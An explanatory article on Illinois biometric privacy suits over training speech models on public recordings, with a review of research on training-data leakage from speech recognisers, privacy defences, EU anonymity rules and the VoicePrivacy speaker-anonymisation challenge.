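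These settlements show that Google knew about biometric privacy law, but not that it thought the law covered training a model on podcasts. Before 2026, the disputes mostly concerned products that recognised people. In the first BIPA settlement over voiceprints, in 2023, the grocer Whole Foods paid $300,000 to 330 warehouse workers whose voices it had used to verify their identity. That was about $900 each before any fees.

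### How the plaintiffs say a recording becomes a voiceprint

The complaint against Google and Loevy & Loevy's *Complaint* (2026) against Nvidia describe nearly the same process:

1. The company gathers public recordings, including the plaintiffs'.
2. Software converts the sound into audio tokens, which carry the speaker's characteristics.
3. A model learns to predict the tokens, and this changes its parameters, the numbers that determine its output.
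4. The parameters now contain the speakers' voiceprints, and the model reproduces them in the speech it generates.
5. If the company publishes the parameters as open weights, it gives the voiceprints to everyone who downloads them.

The evidence for these claims varies a great deal in strength.

### Did the companies use these recordings?

Google disclosed in October 2024 that it had pretrained the dialogue model behind NotebookLM, its research assistant, on "hundreds of thousands of hours of speech data", but did not name the sources. The plaintiffs infer that their recordings were included because they are public, long and clear, and mostly have one speaker. These qualities show why Google might have wanted the recordings, but they are weak evidence that Google used them, because the recordings of thousands of other broadcasters share them.

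In late July 2026 Google and Meta each asked a judge to dismiss the suits, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026). Shopifreaks' *Google and Meta move to dismiss voice actors’ AI training suits* (2026) reports that Google told Judge April Perry it trains on licensed YouTube content, and that Meta told Judge Steven Seeger nothing supports the claim that it used the plaintiffs' recordings. Google also objects that the plaintiffs don't specify which recordings entered its training data, according to Kaamel's *When Does Public Audio Training Become Voiceprint Collection?*. Both motions still appear to be pending.

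As in the wiretap cases, requiring details from the plaintiffs now would favour companies that disclose little, because only the companies have the records. If the judges accept the inference instead, almost anyone with a public recording could sue and then demand the company's records. YouTube's licence doesn't settle the matter, because other people uploaded many of the plaintiffs' recordings, and an uploader can't sign a BIPA release for the speaker.

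Nvidia has disclosed more. In August 2025 it released Granary, a corpus of about a million hours of speech, and named its sources, including the YouTube collection YODAS. The plaintiffs point out that a career interview with the broadcaster Philip Rogers is on YouTube. But YODAS includes only videos with a Creative Commons licence, and its clips can be traced to the original videos, so the plaintiffs could check whether it includes the interview. They don't claim that it does in their account of Rogers.

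Granary is also a poor fit for the plaintiffs' case because Nvidia used it to train Canary and Parakeet, which turn speech into text and can't speak in anyone's voice. Magpie TTS Flow does clone voices and was trained on about 70,000 hours of speech, but Nvidia has not published a full list of the sources of that speech.

### Do audio tokens identify the speaker?

The claim about tokens has the strongest technical basis. Google's own researchers describe the tokens from SoundStream, the company's audio tokeniser, as capturing details "such as speaker characteristics or recording conditions". This fits experiments in which Liang and colleagues could recognise speakers from a similar tokeniser's output.

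However, an ordinary MP3 file also contains the speaker's characteristics, and few people would call it a voiceprint. If the term covered all data that software could use to identify a speaker, anyone who stores a podcast would be storing voiceprints. Acoustic tokens are closer to a compressed recording than to a speaker embedding, because developers make them to reconstruct sound, not to compare speakers.

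Google makes its case on this point most fully in a related suit, *Kogon v. Google*, in which musicians represented by the same law firm object to the training of the music generator Lyria. In its June brief, Google (2026) argues that a voiceprint must measure what sets one person's voice apart and must be able to identify that person. It relies on two earlier rulings about images:

- In *Martell v. X Corp.* (2024), a judge dismissed a claim about software that computed a unique code for each uploaded photo, because the code did not necessarily measure anybody's face. The same judge, Sunil Harjani, is hearing *Kogon*.
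- In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court in California held that a string of numbers computed from a face was not a biometric identifier if it couldn't identify the person.

The plaintiffs reply that the data should be judged by its function, whatever it is called. Their best example is Chirp 3, a Google product that clones a voice from about ten seconds of speech. It produces a "voice cloning key", which Google's documentation calls "a text-string representation of your voice data". A key that can reproduce one person's voice looks a lot like a voiceprint. But Google makes a key only when a customer submits a voice, and it first requires the speaker to record a statement of consent. The plaintiffs infer that Google did something similar to their recordings during training.

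The plaintiffs would have a better answer to *Zellmer* if Google computed an embedding from any of their recordings. Podcast and audiobook platforms display the speaker's name beside the file, and a company that stored the name with the embedding could identify the speaker without needing a database to search.

### Do a model's parameters contain voiceprints?

Some models store voices explicitly, such as multi-speaker synthesisers that keep a table with one embedding for each training speaker and let the user pick a row. A developer could identify the speaker for each row and delete individual rows. If such a table included Illinois residents who had signed no release, the BIPA claim would be fairly simple.

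The models that the plaintiffs describe work differently. During training, the model reads a run of audio tokens and gives every possible next token a probability. It then incurs a penalty of

−log p

where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If it gave that token a probability of 0.25, the penalty is 1.39, and at 0.5 it is 0.69. The software adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the penalty and moves on to the next example. Guessing is easier if the model has worked out from the earlier tokens that the speaker has a deep voice or an Irish accent, so it learns to keep track of such things. Every clip changes the same shared parameters a little, and none of them belongs to Marin or Rogers alone.

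The plaintiffs treat a model's ability to reproduce voices as evidence that it stored the voices it was trained on. AudioLM, the Google research model they cite, is a counterexample. Given three seconds of speech from someone who was not in its training data, it could continue in that person's voice. The details of the voice came from the prompt, and training supplied only a general ability to continue speech in the voice of the prompt.

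They also cite as evidence a 2018 paper, *Disentangled Sequential Autoencoder*, which they wrongly attribute to Google researchers who could swap one speaker's identity for another's. Its two authors worked at the University of Cambridge and Disney Research.

The parameters could still hold individual voices, and they certainly have room for them. At two bytes per number, 192-number embeddings for 100,000 speakers would take up about 38 megabytes, while a model with 800 million parameters takes up 1.6 gigabytes, about 40 times as much. A model might retain the voice of a narrator with hundreds of hours in the corpus and nothing specific about a guest who spoke for a minute. Researchers can measure such memorisation, but the complaints against Google and Nvidia rest mainly on how the models work, not on tests of what they retained.

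The plaintiffs may have a stronger claim against the software used in training than against the model itself. Developers use speaker embeddings to separate the people in a recording and to find clips of the same person. Nvidia has reported that its Magpie training process uses speaker verification models to judge examples, and such models normally compute embeddings. If Nvidia ran software like this on recordings of Illinois residents, it computed data that can identify them, even if it deleted the data soon afterward. BIPA requires a release before collection, so the claim would not depend on what the finished model contains. Nobody outside Nvidia knows whether the process involved any of the plaintiffs' recordings.

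### Publishing the weights

Nvidia released several speech models, including Canary, Parakeet and the conversational model PersonaPlex, for anyone to download from Hugging Face. The plaintiffs call this an irreversible disclosure of biometric data because Nvidia can't recall the copies. They are right about the copies, but the disclosure claim holds only if the models' parameters contain voiceprints.

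Open weights also let outsiders look for evidence. Magenta RealTime is an open relative of Lyria with 800 million parameters. Google argues that the musicians had the whole model available and did not name one speaker whom a listener could recognise from its output. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because Google trained Magenta RealTime mostly on instrumental music.

A proper test of whether a speech synthesis model retained the plaintiffs' voices would need a comparison group. Suppose an expert generates 10,000 voices with the model and compares each with the voices of the seven people suing Google and Nvidia. At a false-match rate of 0.1%, about 70 of the 70,000 comparisons would match by chance. The expert could repeat the test with seven similar broadcasters whose recordings all date from after the model's training. If the plaintiffs matched much more often than these broadcasters,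 that would be good evidence that the model had retained the plaintiffs' voices.

PersonaPlex is easier to check because Nvidia restricted it to 18 ready-made voices, each stored as its own embedding. A plaintiff could compare her recordings with all of them in an afternoon.

### Collection, profit and recognisable output

Google's remaining objections in *Kogon* concern individual BIPA rules. It argues that the law requires a release only if a company takes an active step to obtain a voiceprint, and that holding a recording from which someone could compute one is not enough. It reads the ban on profiting as a ban on trading biometric data, which would let a company sell a product developed using such data.

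Google also argues that nobody has identified an output that sounds like a plaintiff. This is a good defence to the claims under the Illinois Right of Publicity Act, which protects a person's identity, including their voice, from commercial use without consent. It matters much less under BIPA, because a company that collects a voiceprint without a release breaks the law even if it never generates speech.

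In the privacy notice for ProducerAI, its music tool, Google warns users that the models "may extract a biometric voiceprint from your vocal recording". Google replies that the notice covers only recordings that users upload. This explanation is reasonable, but the notice still shows that Google accepts that a generative audio model can involve extracting voiceprints.

Judges have sometimes read the word broadly. In 2022, a judge let a customer sue over a drive-through ordering system that allegedly measured features of his voice such as pitch and volume, according to Kaamel's discussion of *Carpenter v. McDonald's*. The argument that no one can prove a particular file was used is also spreading beyond speech cases. Meta raised it in November 2026 against people who say it trained AI on their faces, according to Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims*. Meta also claimed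 that it is exempt from BIPA because it owns a financial services company.

### What the plaintiffs want

Besides damages, the plaintiffs ask the court to make Google

- stop collecting voiceprints from Illinois recordings without a release,
- name the sources of its voice training data,
- destroy the voiceprints it already has, and
- destroy its voice models or retrain them without the unlawfully obtained data.

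The plaintiffs make similar demands of Nvidia. Disclosing the sources might help the most people, and it would let a court decide from evidence whether the companies used these recordings.

Destroying a model is a drastic remedy, but regulators have required it before. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made the photo app Everalbum delete face recognition models built with its users' pictures. Everalbum was a small company with one main use for its models, whereas the speech models at issue here are part of products with millions of users. Retraining would also not remove the copies of Nvidia's open models already on other people's computers. Removing individual voices from a finished model would cost less than retraining, if it can be done reliably.

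Identifying the class members would create another privacy problem. The plaintiffs define the class as everyone whose voice Google extracted from a recording made in Illinois, including interview guests and callers to radio shows. One of the methods they suggest for finding these people is to run speaker identification on Google's training corpus, which would require an expert to compute voiceprints for many people who never agreed to it.

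Even a complete victory under BIPA might not protect the plaintiffs' livelihoods, because a model trained only on consenting speakers would compete with Dorcus just as much. The plaintiffs put the usual rate for human narration at $250 to $400 per finished hour, and synthetic speech costs far less.

### Voiceprints in Alexa and Messenger, and a familiar voice in NotebookLM

Four other disputes help show what is unusual about the Chicago suits.

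| Dispute | What the company allegedly did | Main question | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Meta in Chicago | Trained models on public recordings | Did it use these recordings and extract voiceprints? | Motions to dismiss, apparently pending |
| Alexa Voice ID | Made voiceprints to recognise customers | Did Amazon explain this clearly enough? | Going ahead as a class action |
| Messenger, Illinois user | Made voiceprints from her audio | Could the data identify her? | Meta lost a motion, June 2026 |
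| Messenger, California user | Made a voiceprint from his audio | Did this break an anti-hacking law? | Dismissed, September 2026 |
| David Greene v. Google | Imitated his voice | Is the voice his? | Allowed to continue, October 2026 |

Amazon built Voice ID to recognise who is speaking, so the Alexa case is mainly about notice. Amazon told customers that Alexa would learn their voices, but did not say that it was collecting a voiceprint, a biometric identifier. The judge let the claim continue for that reason but called it "a close call", according to Duane Morris' *Illinois Federal Court Allows Amazon “Alexa” Privacy Class Action To Proceed*. Legal Newsline reports that Judge Franklin Valderrama has since let the 2019 suit go ahead as a class action. If customers who trained Alexa to recognise them can win because the notice was vague, a company that gave no notice has little defence once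 a court finds that it made voiceprints.

The Messenger case is closer to the training suits because Meta disputes that it had anything that could identify the user. Natalie Delgado, an Illinois resident, sued in 2023, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let part of her case continue in 2024. The judge later denied Meta's request for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. That decision, unsealed in June 2026, left open whether Meta had obtained her recordings in a way that could identify her, according to Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims*. Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create* concludes that a company can be at risk if its voice data could identify people, even if it never uses the data that way.

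This ruling helps the Chicago plaintiffs, especially because it came from a court that has to follow *Zellmer*. But Delgado knew that Meta had handled her audio, because she had used its product.

Messenger users' legal options depended heavily on where they lived. A Californian with a similar complaint couldn't rely on BIPA and sued under an anti-hacking law instead. A judge dismissed his case in September (MediaPost, *Meta Defeats Privacy Suit Over 'Voiceprints'*, 2026), having earlier called Meta's privacy and use terms "controlling" (Law360, *Meta 'Voiceprint' Privacy Suit Turns On Use Terms, Judge Says*). Under BIPA, general terms of use don't replace a written release. People whose voices are in a training corpus may never have accepted any terms, in which case this defence wouldn't work against them.

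David Greene, a former host on the US public radio network NPR, has a different complaint: he says the male voice in podcasts generated by Google's NotebookLM imitates his. In October 2026 a California judge overruled Google's demurrer, an argument that the suit would fail even if everything in it were true (Coats, 2026, *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*).

Greene may not need a voiceprint or a training file to support his claim. In 1988 a federal appeals court let the singer Bette Midler sue Ford over an advertisement in which another singer imitated her. Ford hadn't copied any recording of Midler's voice, but the court held that a company may not deliberately imitate a widely known singer's distinctive voice to sell a product. Google cites the same ruling against the musicians in *Kogon*, who don't claim to be widely known.

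Google says that the NotebookLM voice belongs to a professional actor it paid. The Washington Post's February 2026 report on the suit described a forensic comparison that gave 53% to 60% confidence that Google had trained the model on Greene's voice. This is weak evidence for his claim because an actor who naturally sounds like Greene could produce a similar score. Greene could test this by asking Google for the actor's original recordings and comparing them with the NotebookLM voice.

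## Extracting training data from speech recognition models

The Illinois plaintiffs infer from the design of speech models that the parameters must contain their voices. Researchers have tested the narrower question of whether an outsider can recover private words from a finished model's training recordings, or find out which recordings the developer used. Both depend on memorisation, a model's retention of details of particular training examples. Speech recognisers are susceptible to memorisation because they learn which words tend to follow one another as well as how words sound. This helps them transcribe a mumbled word from its context, but it can also make them add a word that nobody said.

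### Covering a name with noise

Amid, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Extracting Targeted Training Data from ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It*, exploited this weakness. The team, at Google, trained a recogniser on LibriSpeech, about 1,000 hours of English audiobooks, and treated the characters' names as if they were private. Their attack, noise masking, works like this:

1. The attacker picks a sentence in which a name follows the word "mister".
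2. Software replaces the name, plus a tenth of a second on either side, with silence or with a noise such as café chatter.
3. The model transcribes the altered recording, and the attacker reads what it wrote in the gap.

In the paper's example, the name "Soames" was covered in the audio and the model transcribed "Havisham", another name from the training set. The table counts such cases separately from exact recoveries. In each cell, the left figure is for silence and the right figure is the average across five kinds of noise.

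| What the attacker has | Exact name | Any name from the training set |
|---|---|---|
| The original training recording, with the name covered | 11.8% / 7.9% | 55.2% / 52.2% |
| The words of a training sentence, read by a synthetic voice | 1.6% / 2.7% | 32.0% / 46.8% |
| A recording of a similar sentence that was not in the training set | 0.9% / 2.3% | 49.1% / 46.4% |
| The words of such a sentence, read by a synthetic voice | 1.9% / 2.5% | 35.8% / 47.7% |

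An attacker with the original recording usually knows the name, so the top row matters mainly to a developer checking its own model or to someone whose copy has the name bleeped out. Without the recording, the attack recovered the right name no more often for training sentences than for sentences outside the training data. The few correct names are probably common ones. An attacker who knows only the words could therefore collect names from the corpus, but could not learn which name belonged in which sentence.

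Even the 11.8% depends on knowing how long the name lasted. The rate fell to about 6% when names were covered with a fixed-length silence. Novels also repeat their characters' names, often in one narrator's voice, so a name spoken once in a phone call is probably harder to recover.

### Newer models leak fewer names

Developers now often train an encoder on a huge amount of speech without transcripts, then fine-tune it on a smaller transcribed set. Jagielski, Thakkar and Wang (2024), in *Noise Masking Attacks and Defenses for Pretrained Speech Models*, tested whether names leak from the untranscribed speech too. An encoder produces no text, so they fine-tuned it into a recogniser on LibriSpeech sentences from which they had filtered out names with titles. Any such name that the recogniser then filled in correctly had to come from the untranscribed speech.

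The attack recovered the exact name for about 1.5% of training recordings and for none of the roughly 80 test recordings. The leak was much smaller than in 2022, even though the team counted the attack as successful if any one of five noises worked. They suspect shorter training on transcripts is the reason. Letting the attacker discard doubtful answers raised the share of correct names among the rest to at most 8.5%.

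Noise masking could miss some memorisation, even when it extracts little data, as it did here. A model that transcribes a training recording perfectly may have memorised it or may just be good at recognising speech. *Unintended Memorization in Large ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It* (Wang, Thakkar and Mathews, 2023) separated the two by adding recordings to the training data that no model could transcribe from general skill. In these recordings, a synthetic voice read seven random words at four times normal speed. Models that had not trained on them got almost every character wrong.

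The team then ranked each planted clip by its error rate against 20,000 similar clips that the model had never met, and computed

exposure = log₂(20,000) − log₂(rank).

A clip that ranks first gets the maximum exposure score of 14.3, while one at the middle rank of 10,000 scores 1. In a model with 600 million parameters, clips that appeared 16 times in the training data nearly always reached the maximum. Similar clips at normal speed showed little exposure, because the model could transcribe them whether or not it had trained on them. Memorisation is therefore easiest to detect in odd and repeated recordings. A speaker with a severe speech impairment might be more exposed for the same reason, although this experiment did not test real speakers.

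### Was this recording in the training set?

Membership inference tries to detect whether a developer trained a model on a recording, without recovering any of the recording. It usually relies on the model's confidence, which tends to be higher for examples it was trained on. But confidence may also be higher because a recording is short, clear or from a source similar to those in the training data.

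Dong and colleagues controlled for this in their 2026 study of Audio Flamingo 3 and Music Flamingo. They ran recordings through each model, computed 30 measures of its confidence in its answers, and trained a simple classifier on those measures. They also trained "blind" classifiers without using the audio language model, relying only on the file's length and size, the words, or basic properties of the sound. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC) for Audio Flamingo 3. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

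| Speech dataset | Attack on the model | Best blind classifier |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | 0.938 | 1.000 |
| GigaSpeech | 0.876 | 0.789 |
| TED-LIUM | 0.700 | 0.987 |
| VoxPopuli | 0.620 | 0.667 |
| SPGISpeech | 0.519 | 0.520 |

The attack's success on LibriSpeech is weak evidence of memorisation, because a blind classifier told training files from test files perfectly by their length, size and word count. On SPGISpeech, whose training and test recordings are well matched, the attack was barely better than guessing. The GigaSpeech result is harder to interpret because the attack beat every blind classifier, which might reflect memorisation or just better use of the differences between the files.

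Dong and colleagues also conclude that the models memorise the link between a voice and its words. When they replaced the sound of the VoxPopuli recordings with silence, noise or a synthetic voice, the attack's AUC fell from 0.62 to between 0.48 and 0.54. This fits the noise-masking results, where the original recording also mattered. But the AUC could also have fallen because replacing the sound removes acoustic differences between the training and test files, which a blind classifier had found in VoxPopuli. On the two best-matched datasets, the AUC was only about 0.52 even with the original sound, so the evidence that the models memorise this link is weak.

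A cleaner test requires assigning recordings to the training set at random. In *AudioTrace*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 1,285 recordings from YouTube videos published after 1 January 2026, fine-tuned three older audio language models on a random half, and kept the rest for comparison. Blind classifiers were right only 51% to 53% of the time when guessing which half a recording came from, so the two halves were well matched.

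The team also tested the attack with the limited information a real attacker would have. A podcaster, for example, has her recording but doesn't know which transcripts, captions or questions the developer trained the model to produce from it. The team's method therefore has the model write 30 questions about the recording and answer them, then measures how uncertain the answers are. Its AUC was between 0.55 and 0.60, while older methods adapted from text and video mostly scored close to 0.5. When the team used the real training questions and answers, the AUC rose to about 0.82.

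At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of unused recordings, the method flagged 10.4% of the used ones in its best case, Step-Audio-2-mini. If a podcaster thought it equally likely that a company did or did not use her recording, a flag would raise her estimate of the probability that it did to about 68%, or to only 53% for Qwen2.5-Omni. With the real training questions, her estimate would reach about 90%, but only the developer has those. Without them, a flag is a weak basis for a lawsuit. These results are for fine-tuning, in which the model trained on each recording repeatedly. Recordings used in pretraining on a vast corpus may be harder to detect.

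The trace also grew with more training. On one model, the AUC rose from 0.56 to 0.63 over five passes through the data. It reached 0.67 when fine-tuning could change more parameters. That change also made the model more accurate, so developers can't assume that a more accurate model leaks less.

### Was this person in the training set?

Detecting a speaker means finding out whether the training set contains any of a person's speech, perhaps from a different recording, with different words, than the one used for the test. A podcaster seeking payment cares about particular recordings, but a patient may care more about whether the set includes her speech at all, because her presence in a corpus of depressed people's voices would suggest a diagnosis even if nobody recovered her words.

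Shah, Szurley and colleagues at Amazon partly address this question in *Evaluating the Vulnerability of End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition Models*. They attacked single recordings but reported the results by speaker. The attacker compared the model's transcripts with the true words and guessed that recordings with fewer errors came from the training set. Overall, a little over 60% of the recordings the attack flagged were in the training set, but for about 39% of speakers the figure was above 75%.

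The team takes this as a sign that some people are much more exposed than others, but the test may have been too small to show that. It used about 20 hours of LibriSpeech, or roughly 6,000 recordings. If they were spread across the corpus's 2,300 or so training speakers, most people had only a few. If each speaker had two flagged recordings and each flag had a 60% chance of being right, 36% of speakers would score 100% by luck.

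The test would be more accurate if it combined many recordings of one person, because weak evidence adds up. In Sun and colleagues' best case, it would flag about ten of a podcaster's 100 episodes if the developer had trained on all of them, and about five if the developer had used none. A threshold of ten flags would catch about 60% of podcasters whose episodes the developer had used and wrongly identify about 3% of the others. These figures assume that the episodes are independent, which is optimistic because a voice that is easy for the model in one episode is probably easy in all of them.

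### What the defences cost

Developers use word error rate (WER) to measure how much a defence reduces a model's accuracy. WER is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. The last two rows of the table use recordings from Common Voice, which are harder to transcribe than the LibriSpeech recordings used in the other rows.

| Defence | WER without | WER with | Effect on leaks |
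|---|---|---|---|
| Silencing random words and adding noise during training | 4.5% | 4.6% | Exact names: 11.8% to 0.3% under silence, 7.9% to 5.9% under other noises |
| Removing recordings with names | 4.0% | 4.4% | Exact names: about 1.5% to 0.3% or less |
| Removing repeated phrases | 4.0% | 4.0% | Exact names: about 1.5% to between 0.6% and 1.1% |
| Limiting each recording's influence | 4.0% | 4.1% | Exposure of planted clips: as high as 14.3, down to about 1 |
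| Differential privacy, ε = 10 | 3.4% | 8.1% | Mathematical limit per recording |
| Federated learning, less noise | 19.1% | 20.4% | Limit per speaker, if 70 million people take part |
| Federated learning, more noise | 19.1% | 23.7% | Limit per speaker, if 7 million people take part |

Word dropout, proposed by Amid and colleagues, removes a random word from each training transcript and silences it in the recording, so the model learns to transcribe gaps as nothing. This stopped the attack when it used silence but not when it used other noises. Mixing background noise into the training data without word dropout made the leak slightly worse. Combining the two methods worked better, especially at reducing how often the model output any name from the training data, correct or not, but the attack still recovered 5.9% of exact names when it used other noises.

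Removing duplicates works less well for names than for the long passages that text models memorise, because a surname can recur in many different sentences. Jagielski and colleagues had to discard 35% of their data to remove, at most, about 5% of the three-word phrases containing names. Deleting every recording with a name was more effective. However, a developer can delete only the kinds of information it has thought of and can find, and a filter for names would miss a phrase such as "Dad's heart tablets".

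Wang and colleagues limited how much any single recording could change the model by clipping gradients. A recording's gradient is the change to the model computed from that recording during training, and clipping shrinks any gradient larger than a set size. This reduced accuracy only slightly but cut training speed by more than half for the larger model. Clipping the average gradient of a few recordings at a time kept the original speed but protected recordings that appeared often in the training data slightly less well.

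### Differential privacy

Clipping has no guarantee behind it. Differential privacy provides one by adding random noise after the clipping, so that the finished model would look almost the same whether or not a given recording was in the training set. In the definition, the chance of any result with the recording is at most

e^ε × (the chance without it) + δ,

and the same holds with the two chances swapped. Here ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, with smaller values being stronger, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure.

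Suppose a model that never trained on the pharmacy request would fill in "Mill" before "Road" once in 10,000 tries. If the developer adds the request to the training set, an ε of 1 limits the chance to about 2.7 in 10,000. At 4.5 the limit is 0.9%, and at 7.2 it is about 13%. At 10 the formula gives more than 100%, so it no longer limits this result. It still limits rarer ones, as a one-in-a-million chance could rise to at most about 2%. These limits are worst cases, and real attacks usually succeed much less often.

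Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Differentially Private Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning for Large ASR Models*, fine-tuned a 600-million-parameter speech recognition model with differential privacy at ε = 10. Fine-tuning the whole model gave a word error rate (WER) of 12.4%. They reduced this to 8.1% by first training the model on synthetic speech and then fine-tuning only 0.4% of its parameters. Without differential privacy, the WER was 3.4%. A 23-word request like the pharmacy one would have nearly two errors on average at 8.1%, compared with less than one at 3.4%.

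The guarantee covers each recording in the fine-tuning set individually and does not cover the speech used for pretraining. It weakens quickly for people with many recordings. For a narrator who contributed 100, the ε for her voice as a whole could be as high as 1,000, which provides no protection.

### Federated learning with noise

Federated learning keeps recordings on people's devices but doesn't by itself prevent leaks. *A Method to Reveal Speaker Identity in Distributed ASR Training* (Dang, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022) showed that a single gradient can reveal who was speaking. The finished model can also memorise its training data.

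Pelikan, Azam and colleagues (2023), mostly at Apple, added differential privacy for whole speakers in *Enabling Differentially Private Federated Learning for Speech Recognition*. They simulated federated learning by treating 34,753 Common Voice volunteers as if each had a phone. Before averaging, the software clipped each person's changes to the model layer by layer and added noise. The word error rate was 17.8% with ordinary central training, 19.1% with federated learning without noise, and 20.4% or 23.7% with noise.

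The paper reports ε values of 7.2 and 4.5 for these two results, but these are extrapolations that assume about 70 million and 7 million participants, respectively, and an unchanged WER. For the 34,753 people in the experiment, ε was above 10 million in both cases, which provides no meaningful privacy guarantee. The noise has to hide one person among everyone who takes part, which is feasible for a phone maker with a vast number of users. A hospital, or the speakers of a small language, can't get the same protection without losing more accuracy.

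### When does a speech model count as anonymous?

Whether these leaks matter legally in the EU depends partly on whether a trained model is itself personal data. Under the European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024), a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. It is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about the people in its training set, directly or through queries, is "insignificant" for each of them. The assessment has to consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

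Some speech models fail at once. The opinion's own example is a generative model fine-tuned on one person's recordings to mimic their voice, which exists to reproduce personal data. A synthesiser that stores a voice for each training speaker would presumably fail too. For a recogniser or an audio language model, the national authority has to decide case by case, and the experiments above suggest what a developer would have to show:

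- **Attacks on its own training data.** Noise masking should cover names, addresses and illnesses, using the original recordings. Planted clips would show whether the model memorises unusual speech.
- **Matched controls.** A membership test should compare training recordings with others that the developer set aside at random. Without them, a high score may reflect the files, and a low score may mean only that the attack was poor.
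- **Results for the most exposed speakers.** Because the test applies to any person, an average of 1.5% is not reassuring if the same few people account for most of it.
- **The real attacker.** If the developer publishes the weights, outsiders can fine-tune the model before attacking it, as Jagielski and colleagues did. An encoder that outputs no words is therefore not automatically anonymous.
- **The terms of any mathematical guarantee.** An ε means little without the δ, the unit it protects (a recording or a speaker), the stages of training it covers and the number of people who actually took part.

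The opinion also calls for records of where the data came from, how the developer reduced it, and who tested the model and how. It warns that passing tests against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. The warning applies to speech recognition, where a better method of querying the model found traces of training data that earlier methods had missed.

It is less clear how much leakage is too much. Under the opinion, inaccurate, statistically inferred information may still be personal data, which could include a wrong name that a model puts in a gap. A developer could reply that "Havisham" in place of "Soames" reveals nothing about either man, and that a 53% guess about membership in the training data gives almost no information. Both arguments are fairly strong for a general recogniser trained on millions of hours of speech, but weaker for a small model trained on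 patients' speech, where membership itself may reveal an illness.

If a model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to its operation, and under the opinion, unlawful training need not make later use unlawful. If the developer can't document its claim of anonymity, the authority may find that it has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance. The developer is then responsible for the personal data in the model, which is difficult when a speaker asks for her recordings to be erased.

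## Hiding the speaker in the VoicePrivacy Challenge

Differential privacy limits what a model can retain from a recording. Speaker anonymisation alters the recording before training, so that the speaker is hard to recognise but the words stay intelligible. The main public test of such methods is the VoicePrivacy Challenge, a contest that university researchers in France, Japan, Germany and elsewhere have run since 2020.

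The fourth and latest edition began in March 2026. *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues) describes one track for English and another in which a single system must handle English, French, Spanish and German. Teams had until 30 June to submit results for a workshop planned alongside the Interspeech conference in Sydney. The plan includes scores for the organisers' own baseline systems. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed comparison of competing teams' systems, covering 36 systems from 13 teams in the 2024 edition.

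An entry turns each clip into a new one that sounds like a different person, called a pseudo-speaker, while keeping the words and the emotion. It must either choose a pseudo-speaker separately for every clip or use the same one for everybody, so that the new voice never links two clips of one person. The organisers then compute three scores:

- **Equal error rate (EER).** An attacker's verification model tries to match altered clips to known speakers. A higher EER is better here.
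- **Word error rate (WER).** A recogniser trained on ordinary speech transcribes the altered clips.
- **Emotion score.** A classifier labels each clip as angry, happy, sad or neutral. The score is the share it gets right, averaged over the four labels, so guessing gives 25%.

### How one baseline replaces a voice

The baseline that the organisers call B3 takes a clip apart and rebuilds it. It would treat the pharmacy request like this:

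1. A recogniser writes the request down as a sequence of speech sounds. Other software measures the length, pitch and loudness of each sound.
2. A network computes a speaker embedding from the clip.
3. A second network, trained to produce realistic embeddings, invents a new one. Its cosine distance from the original (1 minus the similarity) must exceed 0.3. In the three-number example from the first section, the stranger's embedding would qualify at a distance of 0.56, but the one from another clip of the same person, at 0.11, would not.
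4. The software multiplies the pitch and loudness of each sound by random numbers between 0.6 and 1.4.
5. A speech synthesiser reads out the sequence with the invented embedding, the changed pitch and loudness, and the original length of each sound.

In the resulting audio, a voice that belongs to no real person asks for a reminder to pick up Dad's heart tablets. The background television should be gone, because the synthesiser receives no information about it. The audio still contains the names Mill Road and Priya and the original timing of every syllable.

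### Three attackers

How safe the altered clip looks depends on what the attacker knows. The 2020 edition considered three kinds:

- An **ignorant** attacker doesn't know that anyone altered the clip. He compares it with ordinary recordings of a suspect, using an ordinary verification model.
- A **lazy-informed** attacker knows which anonymisation system the speaker used. He runs the suspect's recordings through it too, so that he compares like with like, but he keeps the ordinary model.
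- A **semi-informed** attacker also runs a large corpus through the system and retrains the verification model on the result. In 2024 this corpus had 104,014 clips from 921 speakers. The model learns to pick up whatever traces of a speaker remain after the alteration.

*VoxGuard* directly compares the last two on a 2024 baseline called B5, which combines heavily compressed speech features and the original pitch with a replacement voice. With 200 altered clips of each target, an off-the-shelf model had an EER of 48.0%, which made B5 look almost perfect. After retraining on altered speech, the same kind of model had an EER of 20.8%. An ignorant attacker would probably do no better than the off-the-shelf model, because his comparison recordings don't match the altered ones in style.

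The challenge has ranked entries against the semi-informed attacker since 2022. This attacker has access to the anonymisation system, which is a reasonable assumption because the code for several baselines is public and anyone can usually buy a commercial tool.

### The strongest systems of 2024

| System | EER | WER | Emotion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered speech | 4.6% | 1.85% | 71% |
| Transcribe the clip, then read the text aloud with a synthetic voice | 49.5% | 3.75% | 30.6% |
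| For each clip, pick at random between that method and voice conversion | 41.3% | 3.2% | 47% |
| Separate words, identity and emotion inside an audio tokeniser | 40.4% | 3.2% | 60.8% |
| Replace the speech features with a blend of other people's | 34.5% | 2.4% | 61% |

The first method passes on only the text, so it hides the speaker almost completely but also loses nearly all the emotion. The classifier recognised almost none of its sad clips. The tokeniser system appears to offer the best balance, but its team did not alter the attacker's training data in the way the rules require. According to Tomashenko and colleagues, this can weaken the attacker and make the protection look better than it is.

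The averages also hide differences between groups. One system had an EER of 34% for women and 20% for men, while another had 24% for women and 37% for men.

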